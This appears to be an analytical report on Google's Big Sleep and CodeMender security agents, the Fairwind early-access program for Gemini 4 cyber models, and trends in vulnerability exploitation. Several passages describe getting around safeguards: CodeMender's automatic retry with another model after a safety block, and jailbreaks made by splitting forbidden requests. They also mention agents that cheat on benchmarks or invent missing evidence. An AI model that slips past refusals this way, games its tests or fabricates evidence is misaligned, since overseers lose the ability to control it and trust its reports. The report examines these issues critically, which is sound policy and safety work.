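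Unlike these benchmarks, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) follows a flaw from discovery to repair. It has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 open source projects, and an agent has to find a vulnerability, produce an input that triggers it and then write a patch. This is very close to what CodeMender does for customers, so it would be a better test of Google's claims than separate scores for finding and fixing. Google does not seem to have published a result on the benchmark.

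### Fixing flaws and exploiting them

In September, Google wrote that it had invested in fixing vulnerabilities from the start and "prioritized it over offensive capabilities like exploitation". Six weeks earlier, Popa and Flynn had presented an exploit as one of 3.5 Flash Cyber's achievements. A Google team was using the model to test the company's own cloud systems, and within two hours it found flaws that could let an attacker run code through public interfaces, as well as a memory-corruption flaw in a sensitive service. It also wrote an exploit that ran code remotely despite standard protections and worked every time.

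These statements are compatible, since prioritizing repairs does not exclude exploitation. Defenders also have good reason to build exploits, because a working exploit is much stronger evidence that a flaw matters than a crash is.

A defender needs an exploit to work only once to show that a vulnerability is exploitable. Reliability matters more to an attacker, because a failed attempt may crash the target and alert its owner. But a reliable exploit also helps defenders test a patch. If the exploit works every time before the patch and never afterwards, the patch has clearly blocked that attack. If it worked only occasionally before the patch, a few failures afterwards could be luck.

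The Gemini 4 scores fit the September statement less well. Carbon gained 12.8 points over Argon on ExploitGym but only three on CWE-bench. It led GPT-6 Astra by 12.4 points in exploitation but only three in repair. However, points on different tests are not equivalent, and Google made the statement about 3.8 Flash Cyber, not Gemini 4. An ExploitGym score for 3.8 Flash Cyber with the guardrails off would be a more direct check, but Google does not appear to have released one.

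## Big Sleep and CodeMender in Google's safety and policy statements

Policymakers and executives are more likely to read about Big Sleep and CodeMender in Google's safety and policy posts than in benchmark tables. The tone of these posts became much more confident between 2024 and 2026, partly because the results improved and partly because Google was writing for a wider audience. The later posts also omit several earlier caveats.

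### How the wording changed

Besides its blog posts, Google has cited the agents in two annual reports, the *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) and the *Progress Report* (2026). It also mentions Big Sleep on a policy page, *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, which it wrote or updated in 2026.

| Text | Result cited | Limits stated | What Google wants from readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, November 2024 | The 2024 SQLite bug | Highly experimental; a specialised fuzzer would probably do as well | Nothing specific |
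| Google's progress report, February 2025 | An unnamed agent that checks code | None about the agent | Trust in how it manages AI risks |
| Walker, July 2025 | The foiled attack | Google "believes" it was a first; agents need human oversight | Help in deploying such tools at scale |
| Popa and Flynn, October 2025 | 72 accepted fixes | Early results; people review every patch | Interest from open source maintainers |
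| Kotsovinos and Flynn, October 2025 | CodeMender's launch, without figures | A person gives final approval | Belief in a "decisive advantage" for defenders |
| Google's progress report, February 2026 | Both agents, without figures | None about the agents | Acceptance of such tools as part of responsible AI |
| Google's policy page, 2026 | Big Sleep, with a link to the 2024 post | Human oversight | Cooperation on AI security |

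In 2024, the Big Sleep team already hoped for "an asymmetric advantage for defenders" but described it only as a possibility. Google Project Zero also aimed to keep the gap between public and private research as small as possible. Google has since moved away from that aim and published little about how either agent now works.

Google next referred to Big Sleep in its February 2025 report, which gave "an AI agent" that checks real code as an example of research into protecting AI models from attack. The report linked to the 2024 post but left out the agent's name and findings. The example is slightly odd because Big Sleep looks for flaws in ordinary software such as SQLite, which doesn't make Gemini itself any harder to trick.

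In July 2025, Walker left out the research team's caveats. He called security agents "a game changer" and wrote that Big Sleep had exceeded Google's expectations. He didn't mention fuzzers, although Google had published no new comparison with them by then. Groß's 2026 comparison, on Chrome's JavaScript engine, was roughly a tie. That result justifies more confidence than the team had in 2024. But fuzzers are an earlier tool, so the tie is hard to reconcile with Walker's claim that agents can give defenders an edge no earlier tool has.

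Google's threat analysts described Big Sleep's role in foiling the attack more carefully than Walker did. Walker wrote that the agent "discovered" the SQLite flaw, but the analysts' 2025 report, Google Cloud's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, says only that Big Sleep "assisted in finding" the flaw.

The two CodeMender posts of 6 October 2025 show how much the audience affected Google's presentation, since Flynn co-wrote both and the evidence was the same. In the more technical post, Popa and Flynn called the results early and their approach cautious, and warned that mistakes in code security could be costly. In the post for the general public, Kotsovinos and Flynn called CodeMender "a major leap" and left out the number of fixes. To their credit, both pairs of writers mentioned that a person approves each patch.

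Google's 2026 progress report omits that detail but otherwise reuses much of Kotsovinos and Flynn's description, including the phrase "major leap". Google added that Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz had shown that AI can find flaws in widely used software "before it's even released". This is true of the 2024 SQLite bug, but not of the 2025 SQLite flaw or the OpenSSL flaw that OSS-Fuzz found. A reader could easily conclude that users had never been exposed.

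Google files CodeMender, a patching tool, under "Responsibility & Safety". In the same progress report, the company says that responsibility "is not only about stopping bad outcomes" but also about spreading AI's benefits. This view is reasonable, but it puts evidence that a product is useful next to evidence that a model is safe, and readers may confuse the two. CodeMender's 72 fixes are not evidence of how much Gemini could help an attacker. That is a question for Google's risk assessments, which it summarises in posts such as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

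Google first presented defensive AI mainly as an opportunity, but by 2026 it was also using the agents to sell security products and presenting defensive AI as a necessity for businesses. In July 2025, Joyce wrote that Google had not yet seen an attack by an AI agent, though she fully expected such attacks. In a white paper for businesses, Google warned that manual patching is "no longer sustainable" against threats that can identify thousands of vulnerabilities in minutes, and urged companies to act now. When it launched AI Threat Defense, a product that includes CodeMender, Google Cloud contrasted its prioritised fixes with the long lists of alerts it said other model providers hand over.

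Some of the stronger language is fair, because Google went from one bug in unreleased code to dozens of fixed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and a product that customers can try. An executive's post can't include every caveat from a research paper. Public claims also invite scrutiny. Google had to narrow its 2024 claim of a first, and journalists pressed it for evidence of the foiled attack. Still, most of the limits are in posts for technical readers, and policymakers are more likely to read the versions without them.

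### The defender's dilemma

Most of these texts rest on the argument that AI could reverse the "defender's dilemma." Google Cloud's *Using AI to reverse the “defender’s dilemma”* gives the usual definition: attackers can choose from many targets and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Google made this argument in a white paper before it announced either Big Sleep or CodeMender, so the agents became evidence for a position it already held.

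Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Fixing half of the flaws lowers this only to 64%, while fixing 90 lowers it to 18%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fixing nearly all of them.

Defenders have never had enough experts to examine all their code, but an AI agent that does expert work cheaply could check every line and every change. Unlike attackers, defenders can search new code before anyone uses it, and as Joyce points out, they own and control their systems, so they can repair what they find. A correct repair is permanent and protects everyone who installs it. An attacker who finds a flaw can lose the use of it once somebody else reports it. So even if both sides have equally good AI, defenders' repairs could accumulate while attackers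 keep running out of flaws.

But attackers get the same technology. Winder, in *Can Google's AI Cyber Defense Initiative come to the rescue*, objects that criminals and states use it to stay ahead, are also well funded, and still need the defender to make only one mistake. If AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw from 2% to 20%, an attacker facing ten remaining flaws has an 89% chance of finding at least one. The defenders would have fixed 90 flaws and be slightly worse off than when they started. With one flaw left, the risk would be 20%. So defenders need either to find almost every flaw or to have much better AI than the attackers.

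The two agents' results support some parts of the argument much better than others:

| What has to be true | Evidence from Big Sleep and CodeMender |
|---|---|
| Agents can do expert work on a large scale | Good for finding flaws: Big Sleep's reports led to fixes for 45 vulnerabilities in V8 in six months |
| Defenders can find flaws before release | Good: the 2024 SQLite bug, and more than 20 vulnerabilities blocked in Chrome in one month, by Google's count |
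| Defenders can find nearly all the flaws | None: a fuzzer found V8 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep missed |
| Repairs keep up with discoveries | Some: 72 accepted fixes by October 2025, but no published acceptance rate |
| Repairs reach users quickly | None: Fedora took more than three months to adopt the 2025 SQLite fix |
| Attackers gain less from similar AI | None: the agents' results don't measure what attackers can do |

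Joyce's point about ownership is right for Chrome, where Google writes the code and distributes the updates. It's much weaker for SQLite, the case she was writing about. Google doesn't maintain SQLite or control most of the devices that run it, so it could only report the flaw and wait. FFmpeg's volunteers control their code but didn't have time to make all the repairs.

CodeMender's work on libwebp may be the best answer to the dilemma. The bounds checks it added can also stop undiscovered overflows, so defenders don't have to find each one before attackers do. Popa and Flynn describe this as a way to eliminate entire classes of vulnerabilities. Google's progress reports and policy page don't mention this work, perhaps because a compiler annotation is less exciting to read about than a foiled attack.

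### What Google asks of governments

On its policy page, Google calls AI a chance for "profound transformation, not incremental gains" in cybersecurity. It also says that AI now helps it "detect and fix vulnerabilities in seconds". The systems in DARPA's 2025 contest averaged 45 minutes per patch, before any human review, though a model may well draft a small fix in seconds.

The page names only one result from either agent, the 2024 SQLite bug, and cites it by linking to the research team's post. Google therefore supports its boldest policy claim with its oldest and most cautious evidence. CodeMender would have been a better example, at least for the claim about fixing flaws.

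Google lists four priorities on the page: AI for cyber defence, secure development of AI, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and supply chain integrity. It asks experts, citizens, companies and policymakers to work together, but makes no specific proposal for a law or public spending in the section on cyber defence.

Some of Google's other recommendations are more useful. Google's white paper on the dilemma called the current focus on AI's future risks "strong and appropriate", but wanted a broader discussion of how to realise AI's promise. Google Cloud recommended building AI securely from the start and developing guardrails for autonomous cyber defences. It also conceded that the balance between attack and defence would keep shifting, and that research and policy would be needed to tip it towards defenders.

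That concession fits the agents' record better than the idea that AI will reverse the dilemma by itself. The weakest points are maintainers' limited time and the slow spread of updates, which better bug-finding doesn't solve. Governments could help with both, for instance by paying maintainers of widely used software to review patches or requiring product makers to adopt urgent fixes within a set time.

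### Whether defensive benefits count in Google's formal decisions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets out how the company tests its most advanced models for severe risks and decides on safeguards. It centers on critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

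Google can release a model that has crossed this threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The framework lists factors that this judgement could take into account:

- how well the safeguards work
- how likely misuse is, and how much harm it would do
- how widely Google releases the model
- what other public models can already do, and how well their developers protect them
- how often similar misuse has happened, and how serious it was

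The list does not include help for defenders. The list is open-ended, so Google could still consider such help, but the framework does not require this or explain how to do it.

The test itself also leaves some room to count defensive benefits. Google asks whether it has reduced the "increase in likelihood of harm" from a release to an acceptable level. If a model helped attackers a little but helped defenders prevent many more attacks, one could argue that its release doesn't increase harm. The framework doesn't settle whether Google may subtract prevented attacks in this way, and its call for "balancing safety with innovation" is too vague to answer the question.

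Defensive AI appears explicitly in one place, as a reason not to recommend stronger protection against model theft. For models past the cyber threshold, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is designed to stop insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. It recommends levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Google acknowledges that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but reasons that "automated cyber-defense" and society's ability to adapt would limit the damage from a theft, so the costs of higher security are "likely not warranted".

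The framework doesn't name Big Sleep or CodeMender, but their results matter for this recommendation because they are among Google's main examples of automated cyber defence. The results support it only weakly, because a state that stole such a model could start searching for flaws immediately, while repairs can take months to reach users. Google does describe the recommended level as a minimum that it may often exceed.

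The framework also allows less security for a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, if the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Google may skip its full capability assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This exception could apply to a scheme for vetted defenders such as the Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the program gave a select group the first access to Gemini 4 Argon. But the exception depends on the small scale of the release, and the framework would allow it even if the testers did no defensive work.

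Google's AI Principles, which apply to all its AI work, do weigh benefits directly. According to its 2025 progress report, the company pursues projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks. Those benefits could easily include defensive uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) goes further, stating that companies "must also weigh and consider defender benefits" because many cyber abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. Google co-founded the Forum, an industry body, and cites its technical reports in the framework. But when Google updated the framework two months after the Forum's paper, it did not add defenders' benefits to the listed factors.

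A good reason to leave out the benefits is that Google would estimate them itself, and its public statements show how easily a promising result gets exaggerated as it is repeated. If benefits could offset a severe risk, an optimistic estimate could justify a dangerous release. But a company that ignored benefits entirely might withhold a model from defenders while attackers used a similar one from elsewhere. Limited releases reduce this problem because defenders can get the model before the public does.

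Outsiders can't tell how much defensive benefits influence Google's decisions in practice. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework had improved but still relied on internal judgement with "limited external accountability". If Google weighs these benefits when deciding on a release, it should publish its estimate of them and the evidence for it, so that others can judge whether the benefits justify the risk.

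## Early access for defenders and the release of Gemini 4

In the second half of 2026, Google gave its strongest security models to vetted defenders first, and it never released some of these models to the public. Early access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have a similar tool.

### From a July pilot to Gemini 4

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Governments and trusted partners get Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in a limited pilot |
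| 2 September | Google launches the Fairwind Program with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and releases the ordinary 3.8 Flash to everyone |
| 30 September | Selected Fairwind partners start to get Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October | Google publishes its safety findings on Argon |
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon, again for vetted defenders first |
| 10 November | Carbon reaches paying customers |
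| November | Japanese institutions gain access |

The public probably got Argon about two weeks after the first defenders. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was "rolling out soon", and Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that defenders would get it first. According to Zorz, the next to get access would be subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's premium plan, and developers who pay to connect their own software to the model.

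The best clue to the date of that wider release is Argon's model card, a short public summary of how Google built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card 13 October. The card for 3.8 Flash has the same date as that model's release, so if Argon followed the same pattern, defenders had it for 13 days before paying customers did.

Defenders' head start with Carbon was also 13 days. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported on 29 October that Carbon had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a key index when hardly anyone outside Google could use it. The two Flash Cyber models have no public release date because Google still reserves them for approved defenders.

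### Fairwind's rules

Flynn writes that Google is giving access in stages, starting with the organisations most important to society. These are governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and makers of software that millions of people depend on.

Google DeepMind says it checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Organisations that pass have to accept several conditions:

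- Each user logs in individually, with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication.
- Only internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams may use the cyber models.
- The organisation keeps track of which employees have access and how they use it.
- Dual-use work must serve defence or academic research.
- Nobody may share, redistribute or sell access.

Ordinary multi-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof, often a code sent to a phone. Attackers can use a fake login page to trick someone into entering both. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, work only on the genuine site, so an attacker can't reuse what a fake page collects.

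The permitted dual-use work includes simulating attacks with the owner's authorisation, analysing malware, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Attackers do much the same things. The work is legitimate mostly because of its purpose and the owner's permission, neither of which a model can easily verify.

Google already had more than 650 partners when it announced the program, but that number doesn't show how many organisations have the strongest models. Google DeepMind writes that "a set of" partners get the cyber models, and Kovacs describes Argon's first users as a select group. Google doesn't seem to have published the size of either group.

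The program is also a way of selling Google's cloud services. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs organisations that aren't customers to a page about becoming one. The arrangement also has a practical benefit, since Google can see who is using a model on its own servers and cut off their access.

### Public models, partner models and the automatic retry

CodeMender's users have different models available depending on whether Google has approved them:

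| Customer | Main models available in CodeMender | Restrictions on exploit work |
|---|---|---|
| Any Google Cloud customer | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | Argon and Carbon may block requests to write an exploit or verify a flaw |
| Fairwind partner with access to the cyber models | The same models, plus 3.8 Flash Cyber and less restricted versions of Argon ("Cyber Permissive") and Carbon ("for cyber") | Fewer |

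Zorz reported at launch that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails". This may be the version the documentation calls "Cyber Permissive", although that name sounds slightly more restrictive.

The third part of the system is an automatic retry. According to Google Cloud, whenever a safety block stops the ordinary version of Argon or Carbon, CodeMender tries again with 3.8 Flash Cyber, or with the ordinary 3.8 Flash for customers without access to Flash Cyber.

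The retry sends a blocked request to a smaller model, not to a permissive version of Gemini 4. A partner who wants Carbon's full ability has to select "Gemini 4 Carbon for cyber" by name. That seems a sensible precaution, since it makes partners choose the most dangerous option deliberately, but a partner who overlooks the setting may mistake the smaller model's work for Carbon's.

When Carbon blocks an ordinary customer's request, a weaker model may still do the work on the retry. This helps a defender whose harmless request set off the safeguard, but it could also help an attacker with a Google Cloud account. The benefit may be small for both. The ordinary 3.8 Flash's score on Vals AI's security benchmark looks like that of a model that repairs flaws well but refuses to trigger them, so the second attempt may often fail too.

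### Google's safety report on Argon

Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber critical capability level (CCL) if its help with high-impact attacks would add severe expected harm without safeguards. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. As a hypothetical example, a model that raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 2% would add $100 million a year in expected harm.

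A benchmark can't measure this directly. A model may write many exploits in a laboratory but add little harm if attackers already have equally good tools. But even a small improvement could matter a lot if it removed the one step that was stopping a capable group.

The cybersecurity part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins with threat models, which describe how attackers might use Argon. It then covers the CCL assessment and elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Elicitation matters because a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or may only have needed better tools or instructions. Naptime's results showed how much difference better tools and instructions can make.

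Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL. This is weaker than finding that it had, and it doesn't mean that anyone has used the model in a severe attack. But it makes the safeguards much more important, because Google can't rely on the model being too weak to do serious harm.

Google evaluated those safeguards separately, for coverage (whether they recognise the requests they should block) and for robustness (whether they withstand jailbreaks). Jailbreaks are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, for example by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. A safeguard needs both coverage and robustness to be useful against a determined attacker.

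Zorz reports that Google said internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested the safeguards. Google also joined the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release. The safety report has a section on independent external testing for cybersecurity. However, Google's framework commits the company to involving outside parties only "where required or appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

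Public results from an outside tester would make Google's assessment easier to judge. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows what such results could look like, though for a competitor's models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, running with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. There is no comparable result yet for Argon or Carbon, though AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

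The parts of Google's report on mitigations and misuse have no separate section on Big Sleep or CodeMender, either as evidence of risk or as benefits to weigh against it. They do have one on the Fairwind Program, which is listed as a mitigation. Google therefore counts restricted access as a way to reduce the danger from Argon, whereas its public argument is that the program helps defenders.

Big Sleep's record belongs in a risk assessment, because finding unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine is the first part of an attacker's work. The 45 flaws that developers fixed after its reports were real and in a program that experts constantly test, so they may be better evidence than a puzzle with a planted bug. Google would still have to determine how many of them an attacker could have exploited, and which models found them.

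In late November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included one for Argon but no separate one for Carbon or either Flash Cyber model. Carbon scored much higher than Argon at writing exploits, so a reassuring result for Argon wouldn't automatically apply to Carbon. Google may well have tested Carbon thoroughly before release.

### How long the adaptation window lasts

Flynn argues that early access gives defenders "a vital adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit the new abilities. Suppose a new model can find flaws that every earlier model missed. If defenders use it first and repair those flaws, attackers who get it later will find much less to attack.

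O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, gives the reason for holding back a model meant to help defenders. The clearest way to confirm a flaw is to show that an exploit works, but a model that can do this can also be used to attack. Google can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, so it tries to control who uses the model and when.

The 13 days that defenders had with each Gemini 4 model are short compared with the time repairs usually take:

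| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Early access to Argon or Carbon | About 13 days |
| A Windows patch reaching 90% of a centrally managed fleet | 7 days |
| A public Firefox fix reaching a released update | 19 days (median) |
| A supplier dealing with a flaw that Project Zero reported in 2026 | 42 days (median) |
| Fedora adopting the 2025 SQLite fix | More than 3 months |

A company that writes its own code and runs it on its own servers could scan the code on the first of the 13 days, review the patches during the first week and install them in the second. But most hospitals run software that other companies wrote. If a hospital reported a flaw on the first day and the supplier took the median 42 days, the fix would arrive 29 days after paying customers got the model.

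Google says partners can produce "deployment-ready patches in minutes," but writing a patch is often the quickest step. The owner still has to check that the patch fixes the cause of the flaw, test it with the rest of the system and find a time to install it. A power company, for example, won't restart important equipment as soon as a patch is ready.

Defenders keep some of their head start after the public gets a model, because the public version has safeguards. Attackers have to get around them, steal a partner's access or use another company's model. The head start could last months if the safeguards hold up well, but it won't be much longer than 13 days if somebody finds a reliable jailbreak in the first week. The price won't hold attackers back for long, since even a million-token response, the longest Argon can write, costs only $10 at the introductory rate.

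Google can't control what other companies release. Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on a test of writing exploits, so withholding Argon protects defenders less if attackers can already use Astra. OpenAI has its own safeguards, but an attacker needs to get past only one company's. An open-weight model of similar ability would be even harder to contain, because anyone can download it and remove its restrictions. Flynn argues that smaller open-weight models may perform poorly on complex repairs, but this doesn't show that they perform poorly on attacks.

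Even Google's own public models can outperform a restricted one. The general-purpose 3.7 Flash, which beat 3.5 Flash Cyber in Google's internal test of 20 programming languages, came out about three weeks after the July pilot began. By that measure, the pilot's partners had a stronger model than the public for only those three weeks, although the public model may refuse more requests.

In September, some of the benefits of training Gemini in cybersecurity reached everyone immediately, not just defenders. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* describes Flash and Flash Cyber as variants of one underlying model, and Google attributes the gains they share partly to that training. The ordinary Flash presumably lacks some of Flash Cyber's specialised skill.

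New models also arrive quickly. Fairwind partners got 3.8 Flash Cyber on 2 September, and the first of them got Argon four weeks later and Carbon four weeks after that. If each model finds flaws that the previous one missed, partners have to search the same code again while still repairing the flaws from the last search. A partner with few people to review patches could fall further behind with each release, even though it always has the best model.

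A longer window would give partners more time, but it would also keep the model from defenders outside the program. Google was also using the delay to adjust Argon's guardrails with feedback from early testers. Security teams can show Google which legitimate tasks a safeguard blocks. Two weeks may be enough for this feedback, even if it is too short for most repairs.

### Whether anyone can count the fixes

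The obvious test of the argument is to count the flaws partners fixed before each model's public release, but Google doesn't seem to have published such a count. Much of the code belongs to companies and governments that keep it private, so outsiders can't look for the fixes themselves, as they can with open source projects.

Google may not be able to count its partners' fixes either. Google Cloud says that none of Google's engineers can read customers' data in CodeMender's production system. The company deletes session data within seven days and does not keep findings or patches in long-lived databases. These are good privacy rules, since a database of unfixed flaws in hospitals and power networks would be valuable to an attacker. But they mean Google would have to ask its partners what they had fixed.

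It could do this without exposing anyone. Each partner could report how many flaws it confirmed, how many it repaired and how many of the repairs were in use before the public release. Google could publish the combined totals. To show what early access added, partners would also need to run the best public model on the same code, because that model would have found some of the flaws anyway.

Google has given more detail about how its own teams used Argon. Agents replaced 32,000 lines of speed-critical code in libgav1, a video decoder, with Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The new decoder produces identical video and runs 2.7 times faster than an earlier Rust version. Other agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, though that work is still going through audits and testing.

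Rewriting code in Rust could be one of the best uses of early access, because it can remove flaws that nobody has found. But it is slow, and so hard to finish in a two-week window. The Fuchsia code was not ready for use when Google announced Argon.

### The flaw in hospital software

One example Google gave at Argon's launch came from Wiz, its cloud security subsidiary. Wiz's Scan for Good program looks for serious weaknesses in critical public infrastructure and fixes them for free. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it.

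All of this comes from Google. The software's name and patch status were not public at launch, and neither its maker nor any affected hospital seems to have made a public statement since. It is unclear who rated the flaw critical or whether anyone had already used it to take patients' data.

The secrecy is reasonable for now. If Wiz follows a 90-day rule like Project Zero's and reported the flaw on 30 September, the deadline would be 29 December. Naming the product before then could lead attackers to a flaw that hospitals haven't fixed. Healthcare software can be slow to update because a failed update may interrupt care.

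The claim that earlier models missed the flaw does not by itself show that Argon has a new ability, because a model that misses a flaw in one attempt may find it in a later one. To establish a new ability, Google would have to disclose how many attempts each model made and with what tools.

The case still supports the adaptation argument in one respect. If Google's description is accurate, a defender used a new model before paying customers had it and found a dangerous flaw in software that many hospitals depend on. A fix from the supplier would help all of these hospitals, including those with no connection to Fairwind, though whether it comes in time depends on when each one installs it.

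In one of Wiz's tests, Argon examined live web systems without seeing their source code, and did better than 3.8 Flash Cyber at finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they were real. Attackers normally can't read the code of private software, which gives its defenders an advantage. A model that can find vulnerabilities without the code reduces that advantage.

A public CVE entry would settle most of the open questions about the hospital flaw. It would identify the product and the affected versions, and could credit Wiz. An acknowledgement from the software's maker would be better, because the maker knows how many hospitals were exposed.

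### Defenders outside the program

Google's priorities make sense if it can admit only a limited number of organisations. A flaw in a phone network or a widely used platform can affect millions of people, and a large operator is more likely to have staff who can use the tool safely. But the rules favour organisations that already have good security. A small hospital with one general IT technician, for example, has no internal security team to give access to.

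The ban on sharing makes this worse. A security company in the program can't share its access with a client that has none, even if the client needs it more. The rule is reasonable, because without it Google would quickly lose track of who was using the models, but it leaves small organisations dependent on help from others.

Google offers some of that help. Flynn reports that its charitable arm, Google.org, has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which have given free support to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. That is about $29,000 for each organisation. The clinics may help a small hospital more than access to Carbon would, because they provide people who can install updates and correct bad settings.

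Informal groups of open source maintainers, such as the volunteers behind FFmpeg, may have trouble passing an organisational background check or applying through a Google Cloud account team, even though many Fairwind partners probably use their software. Some maintainers receive patches through OSS-Fuzz, but that doesn't let them direct a search themselves, even though they may know better than Google which old parts of their code are fragile.

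Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with the public models, so those excluded from Fairwind still have access to AI security tools. The main loss is in verification, because the public models may refuse to write an exploit. Developers without access to a cyber model may therefore have to check more findings by hand, and they tend to have the least time for it.

### Leaks and misuse

The program's strongest safeguard is that the model runs on Google's servers. An attacker who stole a partner's login would not get a copy of the model, and Google could end the access by closing the account. A stolen login would therefore probably do less damage than stolen model weights, which a company can't get back.

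But closing an account doesn't erase what the attacker has already learned. In a few hours, somebody with a permissive model might find several flaws and write exploits for them, then keep using the exploits after losing access. A dishonest employee could do the same, or sell a list of the employer's unfixed flaws, and phishing-resistant login wouldn't stop them because they are supposed to have access.

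The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each partner had an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting its access fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% a year with 65 partners and about 48% with 650. The 0.1% is invented, and not all 650 partners have the most capable models.

Misuse may be hard to catch. Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it when needed, according to Zorz, but it is unclear how this works for the version without cyber guardrails. An attack on a competitor can look like an authorised test of the partner's own network. CodeMender's privacy rules also prevent Google's engineers from reading the code or the findings, so an investigation would depend heavily on automatic alerts and the partner's own records.

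The model itself could also cause harm. O'Shei points out that agents on long tasks sometimes take shortcuts through their test environment or invent missing evidence. Google reported that Carbon's successful attempts to cheat on one benchmark fell to zero, but he questions whether this will hold in real systems that lack clear boundaries. An agent testing exploits in a partner's network could do serious damage if it went beyond the machines it was supposed to test.

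Governments raise a separate problem because some want to collect vulnerabilities as well as fix them. Fairwind restricts dual-use work to defence and research, but the published rules don't cover what a partner must do after finding a flaw in somebody else's software. A government could find a flaw in a popular phone, protect its own staff and never tell the manufacturer. Google could reduce this risk by requiring partners to report such flaws to the supplier within a fixed time, as it does with its own discoveries.

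No misuse of Fairwind access seems to have become public, but the program is only three months old and an incident might stay secret. Google DeepMind's page about the program describes the checks on applicants in some detail but not the penalties for breaking the rules. If Google regularly published figures on rejected applications, suspended accounts and confirmed incidents, readers could see whether it enforces its rules.

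## Whether finding more bugs has helped defenders more than attackers

In May 2026, Google wrote that its work with Big Sleep and CodeMender proves AI "can also be a powerful tool for defenders". That claim is fair for programs such as Chrome, but a single bug can't show whether defenders as a whole have gained more than attackers. The best public evidence on that question is statistics on how many flaws people disclose and how many of those flaws attackers exploit.

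### What Google's analysts counted

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* on 30 September 2026. In it, Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which flaws are discovered and exploited. They examined disclosures and known attacks from January 2025 to August 2026, rated each flaw on GTIG's own risk scale rather than CVSS, and picked out the flaws that AI had probably found.

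Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. GTIG saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But the number of exploited flaws also grew, as Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports:

| Exploited vulnerabilities | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
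|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Total that GTIG rated high risk | 28 | 75 |

High-risk flaws, shown in the last row, account for the whole increase. They rose from about two a month to more than nine, while all other exploited flaws stayed at about eight a month. GTIG calls a flaw high risk if an attacker can use it reliably and widely, without major obstacles. Attackers were therefore using more of the most damaging flaws, so the situation worsened more than the totals suggest.

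GTIG attributes most of the growth to n-days, which are flaws that already have a public patch. Subtracting the zero-days from the monthly totals gives roughly two and a half n-days a month in 2025 and almost seven in 2026. This increase accounts for about four of the seven extra flaws a month, and zero-days account for the rest. Much of the zero-day increase came in August, when GTIG counted 22. Without that month, the 2026 zero-day average would be between nine and ten a month, not far above the 2025 level.

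Half of the flaws that AI had probably found allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. The probable AI finds were also more often rated medium risk (58% against 28%) and less often low risk (39% against 69%). However, only about 3% of each group was rated above medium risk, so the AI finds were no more likely than the others to be among the higher-rated flaws that attackers increasingly use.

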